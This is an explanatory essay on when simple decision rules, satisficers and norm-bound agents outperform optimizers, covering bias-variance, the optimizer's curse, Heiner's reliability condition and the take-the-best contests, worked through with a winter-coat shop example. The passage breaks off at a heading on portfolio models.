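# When do rule-following agents outperform optimizers, and does competition favor maximizers?

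## What separates a rule-follower from an optimizer, and what counts as doing better?

Some agents calculate which available action is best, and others follow simpler rules. Economists, psychologists and statisticians have argued for about a century over which approach serves an agent better, and whether competition eliminates agents that do not calculate or do not always want more. An agent here can be a person, a firm or a computer program, so the argument also bears on whether an AI must optimize relentlessly to compete economically.

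A shopkeeper who sells winter coats decides each autumn how many to order and what to charge. She cannot reorder once cold weather arrives. Each coat costs her $40 and is worth nothing if it is still unsold in spring.

She could work as an optimizer, an agent that uses all the information it has to pick the action that scores highest under its model. From her records, she estimates that at $100 her customers will want 10, 20 or 30 coats, each with a one-in-three chance, and that at $120 they will want five fewer in each case. At $100, an order of 10 coats earns $600, while orders of 20 and 30 earn $867 and $800 on average. No order at $120 averages more than $800, so she buys 20 coats and charges $100.

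She could instead order as many coats as she sold last winter and charge two and a half times what they cost. That is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. Her rule ignores her sales in all earlier winters and whatever she knows about other prices. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) uses nearly the same definition.

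Or she could be a satisficer, who takes the first option she finds that meets a set standard, called the aspiration level. Suppose her household needs $600 from the coats to get through the winter. She starts with the smallest order and considers larger ones in turn, finds that ten coats will bring in $600 at any of the three levels of demand, and orders ten without working out what twenty would earn.

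Finally, a norm-bound agent refuses certain acts, such as lying or breaking contracts, even when they would be profitable. Suppose a supplier offers the shopkeeper acrylic coats at $25 each, falsely labeled "wool", and nobody would ever find out. If she is norm-bound, she refuses. An otherwise identical shopkeeper without the scruple would buy 30 and average $1,250. The cost of norms is the difference between their averages, about $383 a winter.

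### Deciding, wanting and refusing

The term "rule-following agent" covers heuristic users, who are defined by how they decide; satisficers, by how much they want; and norm-bound traders, by what they refuse to do. An agent can easily fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

A maximizer is an agent that always prefers more of what it aims at, whether it pursues that aim by calculation or by rule of thumb. According to Collins's *Four perspectives on human decision making*, Harry Markowitz worked out a method for computing the best mix of investments but invested his own money by the 1/N rule, which splits the sum equally among N options. Nothing suggests that he wanted less money than an investor using his method would. An agent can also optimize without being a maximizer. For example, a shopkeeper might use all her records to find the order most likely to bring in $600,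 but not care about making more than that. A trader bound by norms can also calculate as hard as anyone, by ruling out the forbidden acts and computing the best of those that remain.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. Behavior is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and nothing else about the agent matters. Procedural rationality concerns how the agent reaches its decision.

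### Simon's satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that economists' models of rational choice require a chooser to attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all payoffs on one scale, and know which outcome each act will bring, or at least the probabilities. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that a chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first with a satisfactory outcome, meaning one that meets the chooser's aspiration level. By 1956 he was calling this satisficing.

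Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. An obvious objection is that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both satisfy him, though any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because offers can arrive one at a time and he may have to answer each before hearing the next.

Simon derived the best acceptance price. On any day, it equals the sale price the seller can expect if he refuses that day's offers and sets his acceptance prices optimally from the next day on. If tomorrow is the last day and he expects to get $15,000 then, he should refuse anything lower today. With a fixed final date, he can work backward this way to find the price for each earlier day. But he needs nearly complete information about the probabilities of offers on every later day. A seller without that information starts with a high acceptance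 price and adjusts it as he sees what offers come in, until he gets one he accepts.

This seller would still rather have more money. He stops searching because he cannot tell what further search would bring, whereas another agent might stop because it has no use for more money. Both would take the same $16,000 offer, and they differ only when somebody offers $25,000 at the same time. We can therefore learn little about agents with modest wants from evidence about sellers who stop searching.

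The saving in effort can be very large. Simon tried the approach on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves allow roughly 10^24 legal continuations. He looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

Aspiration levels also adapt, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are not, which keeps a search from running forever. A persistent agent widens its search before it lowers its standard. Simon (1978) allowed in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that choice with adapting aspiration levels might in the long run even match optimal choice, once the resources used in searching are counted. A satisficer may therefore do as well as an optimizer while following a different procedure.

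The same lecture describes two ways planners cope with problems too hard to solve exactly. They can simplify the problem until they can compute the optimum, or keep more of the real problem and look for a satisfactory answer. Simon thought neither approach was better in general. He had worked on a case close to the shopkeeper's, in which a company holds inventories to steady its production while demand fluctuates. He and his colleagues assumed that every cost followed a quadratic curve, which reduced the best decision to a simple linear formula that depended only on the average of the sales forecast, not its spread. The formula was optimal for the simplified company but at best satisfactory for a real one. The shopkeeper's three equally likely levels of demand are the same sort of simplification.

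### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

Her calculation also depends on the probabilities she uses. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished risk from uncertainty, which everyday speech mixes up. Under risk, the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases is known from calculation or past statistics, as in insurance. Under uncertainty, the distribution is unknown, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Producers mostly face uncertainty because production takes time, so they must estimate both what their efforts will yield and what customers will want when the goods are ready.

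Knight conceded that someone who faces a single case turns an opinion into a probability anyway, and that whether the probability was measurable makes no practical difference to that one decision. Defenders of calculation can use this concession.

Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, widened the definition of uncertainty to include any situation where the options, their consequences or the probabilities are unknown. They conclude that optimization under uncertainty is infeasible by definition. That is right if optimizing means finding the act that is in fact best, but an agent can still pick the best act according to its model, since the shopkeeper can always fill in numbers and compute an order. Her computed order may not earn more than last winter's figure would have, because a simple rule can have more bias (systematic error) but less variance (error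 from sensitivity to the particular sample used).

The strongest case for always assigning probabilities and utilities comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if maximizing expected utility with personal probabilities. Savage confined the theory to what he called small worlds. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) defines a small world as one in which the agent can list every possible future state and every consequence of its acts. Savage gave two examples that fall outside this definition, a game of chess and a picnic. Chess has clear rules but about 10^120 possible games, too many to list, and a picnic can go wrong in ways that nobody thought of.

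Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains the restriction by noting that an agent who wants consistent judgments has to consider in advance what she would believe after every piece of news she might receive. If something happens that she never considered, she may have good reason to change her mind in ways the theory's rule for updating probabilities does not allow. Binmore still thinks the theory is a good modeling tool, and objects only to the claim that it is the one rational way to decide everywhere. The shopkeeper's table of prices and demands is a small world that does not include a rival opening across the street in November.

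A further difficulty is that the environment may be non-stationary, meaning that its underlying regularities shift and old data can mislead. Knight also noticed that the situation and the learner both change while the learning takes place. Change does not always mean uncertainty, since a shopkeeper who knows that demand falls by 5% a year can include the decline in her model. Change can also hurt those who follow simple rules. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, discuss a rule for choosing among options that appear one at a time: look at a few, then take the next one that is better than all of them. The rule works well when good and bad options arrive in random order. When the best come first, as potential mates may in a breeding season, later options rarely beat the early ones, and the searcher keeps waiting without success.

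### Four measures of success

How well such a rule does also depends on the searcher's goal. Suppose an employer interviews applicants one at a time and cannot call anyone back. To maximize her chance of hiring the single best applicant, she should pass over the first 37% and then take the next one who beats all of those. This succeeds only 37% of the time. If anyone in the top tenth will do, Todd and Gigerenzer report, she can pass over just the first dozen, even in a pool of hundreds, then apply the same rule and succeed over 80% of the time.

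The four measures that matter most for competing agents are average payoff, chance of survival, payoff relative to rivals, and long-run market share. Average payoff weights each possible payoff by its probability. Survival means still being in business at some later date, which, as Simon pointed out, requires positive profits, not maximum profits. Relative payoff can move in the opposite direction from average payoff. For example, a price cut that costs a shop $200 and its competitor $600 leaves the shop poorer but improves its position relative to the competitor by $400.

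These measures can conflict in the coat trade. Suppose two shops are on the same street, each with its own customers and its own luck. The optimizer orders 20 coats every winter and the satisficer orders 10. Both households spend everything they earn, and a shop that earns less than $600 in a winter closes for good. The optimizer earns $1,200 in two winters out of three and $200 in the other, while the satisficer earns $600 every winter.

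| Measure | Optimizer (20 coats) | Satisficer (10 coats) |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings in one winter | $867 | $600 |
| Chance of surviving five winters | 13% | 100% |
| Winters ahead of the other shop, while both trade | two in three | one in three |
| Share of the street's coat sales in the long run | none | all |

Even by average payoff, which agent does better depends on the number of winters counted. Over three winters, the optimizer's expected total is slightly higher than the rule-follower's, at $1,830 against $1,800. Over four, it is lower, at $2,086 against $2,400, because the optimizer's shop has often closed by then.

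The optimizer's mistake was in what she chose to maximize, not in calculating. She maximized one winter's profit, which was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she really wanted. If she had maximized her total earnings over ten winters, and her model had included the threat of closure, she would have ordered ten coats in every winter but the last. Simon saw people rely on proxies in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two officials who ran the city's playgrounds agreed on the purpose of the program but could not measure what either maintenance or supervision contributed to it. So one judged a playground as green space and the other as a place for guided play, and they quarreled over the budget. The satisficer was safe because of where she set her standard. Had she aimed at an average of $800, she would have ordered 18 coats and run the same risk of closing as the optimizer.

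### Two separate questions

The first question is when rule-following agents outperform optimizers. For heuristics, this is a question about ways of deciding, and researchers usually answer it by comparing accuracy or average payoff. The second question, whether competition favors maximizers, is about aims, and the relevant measures are survival and long-run market share. Under what economists call the market selection hypothesis, competition does favor maximizers, because it eliminates firms or investors that do not behave, in Milton Friedman's phrase, "as if" they were maximizing.

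Even if heuristics beat calculation in every trial, a maximizer could adopt the winning heuristic, as Markowitz did with 1/N, and the market might fill up with maximizers who compute nothing. Even if optimizers always earned more on average, they could still fail, as the shop with 20 coats did. A norm-bound trader couldn't learn from either result what her refusals cost her, because that depends on how other people respond to them. The $383 in the example is correct only if no customer can tell an honest shop from a dishonest one. If customers can tell, her refusal may work as a commitment, a course of action she has bound herself to in advance in a way that others can see and rely on, and they may pay more for a coat they trust.

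## Why can ignoring information lead to better decisions?

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that ignoring information can make a decision more accurate, even when the information takes no effort to get or use. This is a stronger claim than the usual defense of heuristics, which is that they save effort. On the usual view, a shopkeeper who copies last winter's order gives up some accuracy to save an evening with her records, and she should use every record if doing so takes no effort. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that it is irrational to leave out observations one already has.

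Ignoring information can help an agent avoid three problems. A method that fits past data closely also fits the random noise in it. An agent that picks the option that looks best tends to pick one it has overrated. An agent with many possible responses will use some of them at the wrong time.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the shopkeeper wants to know how many customers to expect on an average Saturday. The number varies from week to week with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10. She can average the counts she has kept, or she can ignore them and assume 60 because a friend's shop of the same size gets 60.

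The average of her counts has no bias, because it would be right on average over many possible sets of Saturdays. But she has only one set, and it may contain unusually busy or quiet weeks. The variance of her average is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the counts and n is the number of Saturdays. With σ² = 100 and 25 Saturdays, the variance is 4, so her average typically misses by about 2. The assumption of 60 has no variance, because no sample can change it. Its bias, b, is its distance from the true average.

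Statisticians add the two kinds of error in one formula for the expected squared error of a prediction:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is error that no method can remove. If the shopkeeper is predicting next Saturday's count, it adds 100 whichever method she uses, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The assumption therefore beats the average when b² is less than σ²/n.

With 25 counts, the assumption has a lower expected squared error if it is off by less than 2. With 100 counts, the variance falls to 1, so the assumption must be off by less than 1. If the true average is 61.5, the squared error of the assumption is 2.25, which is better than the 4 she can expect from 25 counts but worse than the 1 she can expect from 100.

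More complicated models behave the same way. Gigerenzer and Brighton took London's daily temperatures for the year 2000 and fitted polynomial curves to samples of 30 observations. A higher-degree polynomial can bend more often, so each extra degree brought the curve closer to the sampled temperatures. But the error on new observations was lowest at degree 4 and rose after that. They then invented a climate whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A degree-2 curve cannot take that shape however much data it gets, while a degree-10 curve can. With 30 noisy observations, the degree-2 curve still made better predictions than the degree-10 curve.

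The same researchers used this idea to explain the success of take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. The user checks clues, called cues, one at a time, starting with the cue that has most often pointed to the right answer. She chooses a city as soon as a cue favors it, ignoring the remaining cues and how much the cues overlap. A more thorough version of the rule reorders the cues by how well each one works once the earlier ones have failed to decide. In tests on city populations, the thorough version predicted less accurately than the simple one, and about as accurately as several complex statistical methods. Because the two versions are otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the simple one does better because it ignores the overlaps. Estimating overlaps from a small number of cities adds variance.

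Al-Najjar and Pai modeled decision makers who could use finely tuned rules but choose coarse ones to avoid overfitting, or fitting rules to chance patterns in a sample. In their model, how coarse a rule should be depends mainly on how much data the decision maker has. A decision maker may even choose a coarser rule when the stakes rise. If the only reason for simple rules were to save effort, higher stakes would instead justify the work of using finer ones.

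### The optimizer's curse

Random errors cause a further problem when an agent compares many options, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose ten suppliers each offer the shopkeeper a deal, and every deal is truly worth $100 to her. She estimates the value of each, with a random error whose standard deviation is $10. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But she chooses the deal with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably too high. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the average value of the highest estimate is

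true value + σ × m

where m is the average of the largest of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten options m is about 1.54, so the deal she chooses looks worth about $115 and brings her $100. For three options it would look worth $108.50, and for thirty about $120. The longer her list, the greater her disappointment.

The problem shrinks when the options differ in true value. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighboring options are $10 apart and the errors are as before, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its value by $5.40 on average. If they are $20 apart, she picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates by $2.10. Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported these overestimates as only $2.20 and $0.50.

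The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is excessive optimism, and that the choice itself may be good. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The shopkeeper gets $100 whichever of the ten deals she takes. She gets into trouble if she also uses the estimate for something else, such as deciding what to pay. If closing a deal costs $110, she expects to gain $5 but loses $10. A shopkeeper who refuses to pay more than $100 for any such deal avoids the loss. Gelman notes that the winner's curse, which affects companies bidding for a contract, has a similar mathematical structure. The lowest bidder has probably underestimated its costs, so it may lose money on the contract.

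The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are more reliable than others, a case that *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses. Suppose the true values of deals vary around $100 with a standard deviation of $5. A familiar supplier's deal looks worth $108, with a typical error of $2, and a stranger's looks worth $112, with a typical error of $10. The shopkeeper should pull both estimates toward $100, and pull the less reliable one further. The fraction of the distance from $100 that she should keep is

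variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of the error)

This is 25/29 for the familiar supplier and 25/125 for the stranger, so the corrected values are about $107 and $102. She would take the worse deal if she chose the higher raw estimate, and the better one if she followed a rule of dealing only with suppliers she knows.

Satisficing gives only partial protection. If all deals are worth $100 and she takes the first that looks worth at least $105, the deal she accepts will look worth about $111 on average. To avoid the curse completely, she would have to ignore the estimates, for example by staying with last year's supplier. Smith and Winkler propose a statistical correction like the one above, which requires more calculation. The curse is therefore a reason to distrust raw estimates, and an optimizer can correct them. The correction works for random errors but doesn't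 help an agent that is optimizing a flawed proxy.

### Heiner's reliability condition

An agent can also know exactly what each response is worth and still not know when to use it. The economist Ronald Heiner built a model of this situation in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983). Suppose the shopkeeper normally keeps her coats at full price until January. In a mild winter she would do better to cut the price in November, but in November she can't be sure what kind of winter is coming. Should she allow herself to cut prices early at all? Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the five quantities that decide the question:

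- π is the probability that the occasion is right for the response (the winter will be mild).
- r is the probability that the agent responds when the occasion is right.
- w is the probability that the agent responds when the occasion is wrong.
- g is the gain from responding on the right occasion.
- l is the loss from responding on the wrong one.

Having the response available pays if πrg is greater than (1 − π)wl. Rearranged, this gives Heiner's reliability condition:

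r/w > [(1 − π)/π] × (l/g)

Heiner called the left side the reliability ratio and the right side the tolerance limit.

Suppose one winter in ten is mild, and an early price cut gains $400 in a mild winter but loses $200 in a cold one. The tolerance limit is 9 × 0.5, or 4.5. The shopkeeper recognizes 60% of mild winters and mistakes 20% of cold ones for mild, so her reliability ratio is 3, below the limit. On average, she gains $24 a winter from correct price cuts (0.1 × 0.6 × $400) and loses $36 from mistaken ones (0.9 × 0.2 × $200). A rule of never cutting prices early would leave her $12 a winter better off.

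Her judgment is much better than chance, and a correct price cut gains twice what a mistaken one costs. She still loses because cold winters are so common that three-quarters of her price cuts happen in them. If she halved her false alarms to 10%, her ratio would be 6 and flexibility would earn her $6 a winter. Under the rigid rule, she gives up $400 in every mild winter. Heiner accepted such losses, since in his model a good set of responses leaves out some that would help on rare occasions.

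Better information may not solve the problem. *Reliability of Decision Making* (Araki, 1990) explains how Heiner's later papers separate the reliability of a signal from the agent's reliability in using it. Suppose the shopkeeper subscribes to a forecast that warns of 90% of mild winters and gives a false warning before 10% of cold ones. The forecast has a ratio of 9, twice what she needs. But if she acts on only 60% of its warnings, and cuts prices 20% of the time when there is no warning, she cuts prices in 56% of mild winters and 24% of cold ones. Her overall ratio is then 2.3, about half what she needs, so she should still stick to the rigid rule.

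More informative signals also tend to be more complicated, which makes them harder to use correctly. Heiner showed that, under certain conditions, overall reliability rises with complexity and then falls. The peak comes after the agent has begun to make mistakes, so the agent shouldn't restrict itself to information it can handle perfectly. He interpreted aspiration levels similarly, as a way to keep an agent to information and actions it can handle.

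Langlois adds a safe action to the model. It always earns 2, while trying to match the environment earns 3 if the agent succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent that picks the right response 60% of the time would average 1.8 by trying to match, so it should take the safe action, but one that is right 70% of the time would average 2.1 and should try to match. In a later paper with Thomas Miceli, Langlois showed that a predictable environment can also favor a rigid rule. If one of two equally valuable states occurs 90% of the time, an agent that identifies the state correctly 80% of the time would do better to always assume the common one.

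Economists usually assume that an extra option cannot hurt, because an agent can always decline to use it. An optimizing shopkeeper who knew her own error rates could calculate that early price cuts cost her $12 a winter, and would adopt a rigid rule against them. Heiner's result therefore counts against agents that overrate their own judgment or cannot measure it. In practice, the shopkeeper would have serious trouble measuring hers, because she will see only about three mild winters in thirty years.

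### The Bayesian reply

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) offers a similar reply in defense of optimizers that predict from data. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, its beliefs before seeing the data, and revises those beliefs as data come in. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change the agent's beliefs.

Sticking to the assumption of 60 customers amounts to having a prior so strong that no data can change it, while relying entirely on the counts amounts to having no prior. The shopkeeper could also blend the two. If assumptions like hers typically miss by about 1.5, the best weight for the average of her 25 counts is 2.25/(2.25 + 4), or 36%, with the rest on the assumption. The expected squared error of this blend is 1.44, compared with 2.25 for the assumption alone and 4 for the counts alone. An equal blend does nearly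 as well, with an error of 1.56.

Parpart and colleagues proved that two well-known heuristics are extreme cases of the same kind. One is tallying, which a fan might use to predict a soccer match by checking which team is ahead on each cue, such as league position or recent goals, and choosing the team that leads on more of them. The usual full-information alternative is linear regression, which estimates a separate weight for each cue from past matches. Ridge regression modifies it by choosing the weights that minimize

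squared prediction error + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term penalizes large weights, a technique called regularization. It is mathematically equivalent to a prior belief that the weights are close to zero, and a larger θ means a stronger prior. Each cue's direction is also fixed in advance, so a higher league position can never count against a team. As θ grows without limit, the weights all shrink toward zero and become equal to one another. Only their relative sizes affect which team the model picks, so the model ends up tallying. A second model penalizes only the information about how cues overlap. With an infinitely strong prior and a suitable decision rule, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

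They then varied the strength of the prior on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression. In all 20, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best, ahead of both the heuristic and ordinary regression. Ordinary regression also beat tallying when the direction of each cue was known in advance. The heuristics regained their advantage over regression when both methods had to learn the directions from the data, since regression could then get some of them backward.

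These results undermine Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if those strategies took no extra effort. A regularized optimizer can match tallying or take-the-best by using an extreme prior, and it usually beats them with a moderate one. On this account, the heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions resemble the real environment. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) similarly describes the benefit of bias as relative, because a model with equally low variance and less bias would do even better.

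But even on this reply, an agent that uses all its data can lose to one that ignores most of them, and the optimizer must avoid fitting the data too closely. How closely it should fit them depends on the prior, which has to come from somewhere other than the sample. Parpart and colleagues say that more information always helps a correctly specified Bayesian model, but outside a small world nobody can be sure that a model is correctly specified. They also leave open whether people can compute the intermediate solutions. If people can't, a heuristic may be the best method available to them.

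Defenders of heuristics raise further objections. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) argues that the Bayesian account covers only basic heuristics in simple problems and assumes a lot of knowledge about possible states and outcomes. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides with a model in which the agent may be unsure how strong its prior should be. The less sure it is, the fewer cues it should consult. In this model, heuristics approximate the Bayesian answer when the agent has a precise prior, and are the Bayesian answer when it doesn't. The paper tests the idea on seven AI models over 7,875 trials and estimates that assigning longer reasoning reduced accuracy on highly uncertain questions by 17.3 percentage points. The questions were written to meet the paper's own criteria for uncertainty, so the result shows that such cases exist,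 but not how common they are.

### Knowing which rule fits

Whichever side is right about the theory, an agent still faces the selection problem of having to choose a heuristic, or the strength of a prior, before it knows how well either will work. Parpart and colleagues tried a range of prior strengths on each data set, scored them on test cases, and found that an intermediate strength predicted best. An agent making a real forecast has to choose a strength before the outcome is known.

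Psychologists call the study of how heuristics fit their environments ecological rationality. Some of the findings describe conditions an agent can check in advance. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, early research found that tallying does well when the cues overlap, when there are no more than ten past cases for each cue, and when the cues together explain no more than half the variation in the outcome. The shopkeeper could easily count her cases, but she would have to use the same small sample to estimate how much the cues explain.

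A rule with no bias can still lose to another rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with unrelated cues, each of which outweighed all the weaker ones combined. Take-the-best has no bias there, but it lost to its more thorough version. It won in another artificial environment with a different pattern of cues. In both cases, almost all of the difference came from variance, which depends on the sample size as well as on the rule and the environment.

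When the shopkeeper has too few Saturday counts to estimate the average well, she also has too few to tell whether her assumption is good enough. With 25 counts, she should keep her assumption of 60 if it is off by less than 2. She could test it by switching to the average of her counts whenever that average differs from 60 by more than 2. But the average of her counts typically differs from the true average by 2. If her assumption is off by only 1, she will wrongly abandon it about 38% of the time. If it is off by 3, she will wrongly keep it about 30% of the time.

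People can disagree about which rule fits even after seeing the results. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) compares simple and complex models under stable and shifting conditions. One test used hospital records to score how well each model ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In its worst period, the neural network scored 0.740 and the simple model 0.716. The paper named the simple model the winner because its performance hardly changed over time, while the network's dropped sharply. But a hospital that wanted the most accurate ranking even in the worst period would choose the network.

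An agent that faces the same kind of problem many times can learn how much weight to give its data. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational model of how heuristics are discovered, based on meta-learning, or learning across many related tasks. A chain with 200 shops could do something similar with very little computation. For each shop, it could take the gap between the assumed number of Saturday customers and the average of 25 counts, and square it. On average, the squared gap equals the squared bias of the assumptions plus 4, the variance of that average. If the squared gaps average 6.25, the assumptions are typically off by about 1.5 customers, and the chain should give the counts a weight of 36%. A single shopkeeper can't work out this weight from her own Saturdays. The chain can also use it when it opens another shop,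 provided the new shop is like the other 200.

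## In which contests have simple rules beaten optimization?

The best-known contests between simple rules and statistical models began in the 1970s, when the psychologist Robyn Dawes tested multiple regression against a simpler way of predicting outcomes such as students' grades. The simpler model gave the predictors equal or random weights and kept only their signs, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favor. Dawes called such models "improper" because their weights aren't fitted to the data. In a 1974 paper with Bernard Corrigan and another in 1979, he reported that they predicted about as well as regression and sometimes better. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, distinguished colleagues told him at conferences that this was impossible.

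The early tests were slightly unfair to regression. Researchers fitted it to half of the cases and scored it on the other half, but they did not do the same for equal weights. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested both methods the same way on 20 data sets. They also tested take-the-best, which ignores both the weights and most of the cues.

### Take-the-best against regression

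Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, illustrate take-the-best with the question of which of two American cities has the higher rate of homelessness. Each cue is a yes-or-no fact about a city, coded 1 if it points to a higher rate. The user ranks the cues by their validity in past cases:

validity = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

The table lists the cues in order of validity, which is calculated only from pairs of cities that differ on the cue. Rent control comes first with a validity of 0.90, meaning that in nine out of ten such pairs, the city with rent control had more homelessness.

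| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To compare Los Angeles with Chicago, the user checks rent control, sees that only Los Angeles has it, and picks Los Angeles. Chicago and New Orleans both lack rent control, so she moves on to vacancy rates and picks Chicago. Both answers are right, but she wrongly picks New York over Chicago because of rent control. Across all six pairs she gets five right and checks two cues per pair on average. Tallying, which counts the 1s, uses all six cues every time and gets the same five right.

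In the full test, Czerlinski and her colleagues randomly chose 25 of 50 cities. Each method learned what it needed from those cities and then answered questions about pairs from the other 25. The other data sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues, and their subjects included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and high school dropout rates. The table gives average scores over all 20 data sets. Guessing would score 50%.

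| Method | Cues used per decision | Correct when fitting known cases | Correct when predicting new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on cases it had already seen, but it lost nine points on new ones, while take-the-best lost four. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to trail regression by five to ten points. Minimalist differs from take-the-best only in the order of its cues, yet it scored six points lower, so take-the-best's accuracy depends on learning which cues work.

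A three-point lead over regression is small, and it depends on details of the test. In the homelessness data, the researchers had split every numerical cue at the median. A city barely above the median for unemployment was therefore treated the same as the city with the highest unemployment, and regression could not use the difference. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* reports that take-the-best either won the contest or at least tied with regression, depending on the exact specifications.

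In Parpart and colleagues' rerun of the house-price test, take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 comparisons but lost when both learned from 100. Ordinary regression is also a weaker benchmark than the regularized versions described earlier, which predicted best on all 20 data sets. The 1999 contest therefore shows that a simple rule can beat a method many researchers use, but not that it can beat the best available optimizer.

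### Machine-learning opponents

In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a neural network and a program that builds decision trees. Each method had to say which of two German cities has more people. Take-the-best matched or beat all the others when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when they learned from more. But Chater's team scored each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which favors methods that memorize. Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 and scored the methods only on new cities. Take-the-best then won at every sample size, and Brighton found similar results in most of the 20 data sets.

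The results were closer in a larger contest. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann trained each method on half of the objects in each of 63 data sets. Logistic regression, which is regression for yes-or-no outcomes, got 74.7% of new comparisons right, decision trees got 74.6%, and take-the-best got 74.3%. A rule that always relied on the same single cue got 73.4%, and tallying came last with 72.5%.

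Tallying did much better when the methods had seen only a handful of comparisons. At that stage it was generally the most accurate of all. Şimşek and Buckmann explain why rules like this learn so quickly. Suppose a cue is right with probability p, and the agent has seen one past comparison, from which it guesses the direction of the cue. The guess is correct with probability p, so the agent's chance of deciding the next case correctly is

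p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p)

If a cue has a validity of 0.90, someone who infers its direction from one past comparison will be right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who already knows the direction. Three past comparisons raise this to about 88%. For any cue, a single comparison gives at least 83% of the cue's maximum accuracy. Tallying only needs to learn each cue's direction, while regression also has to estimate how much each cue should count.

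*Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) added random forests, which average many decision trees, and other powerful methods as competitors in a test on 56 data sets. On average, the simple rules were a few percentage points less accurate than the best algorithm, but in many data sets they were the most accurate for at least some sample sizes. Whether a few points matter depends on the use. A lender making 100,000 decisions a year would make 3,000 more mistakes with a method three points less accurate, and a competitor could profit from the difference.

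### When one cue is enough

The scores are so close partly because many comparisons are easy. In four of the six pairs of cities in the first table, one city scores at least as high as the other on every cue. Decision researchers call this dominance, and any method that has the directions of the cues right will choose the dominant city. For the other two pairs, if we keep a running count of the 1s down the list, New York is never behind Chicago, and Chicago is never behind New Orleans. This is called cumulative dominance, and it guarantees that all models whose weights are positive and never increase down the list will make the same choice. Take-the-best, tallying and all other such models therefore give the same answers about these four cities, including the wrong one. Şimşek found in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* that both patterns are common in 51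 natural data sets.

Take-the-best also does well when each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Once a cue favors one city, the later cues can't reverse the decision, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring them. If take-the-best checks the cues from highest weight to lowest, it makes the same choices as a linear model with those weights. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this structure in only four of the 20 data sets, so it cannot account for most of the rule's success.

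Correlated cues also help take-the-best, because the later cues mostly repeat what the first has shown. Having few cues helps too. Giving each of eight cities its own profile takes at least three yes-or-no cues, which allow 2³ = 8 combinations. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce when there are no more cues than this minimum. They counted through the possible environments with fewer than 1,000 objects and found that take-the-best beats tallying in most of those with scarce information. Tallying catches up as cues are added, because later cues can outweigh an error in an early one.

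People can learn from feedback which structure they face. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, volunteers played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Their choices came to match take-the-best more often when it was usually right, and matched it less often when a rule that weighed all the cues was usually right. Such learning partly solves the selection problem, but only for an agent that soon finds out whether each answer was right.

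### Equal division against fourteen portfolio models

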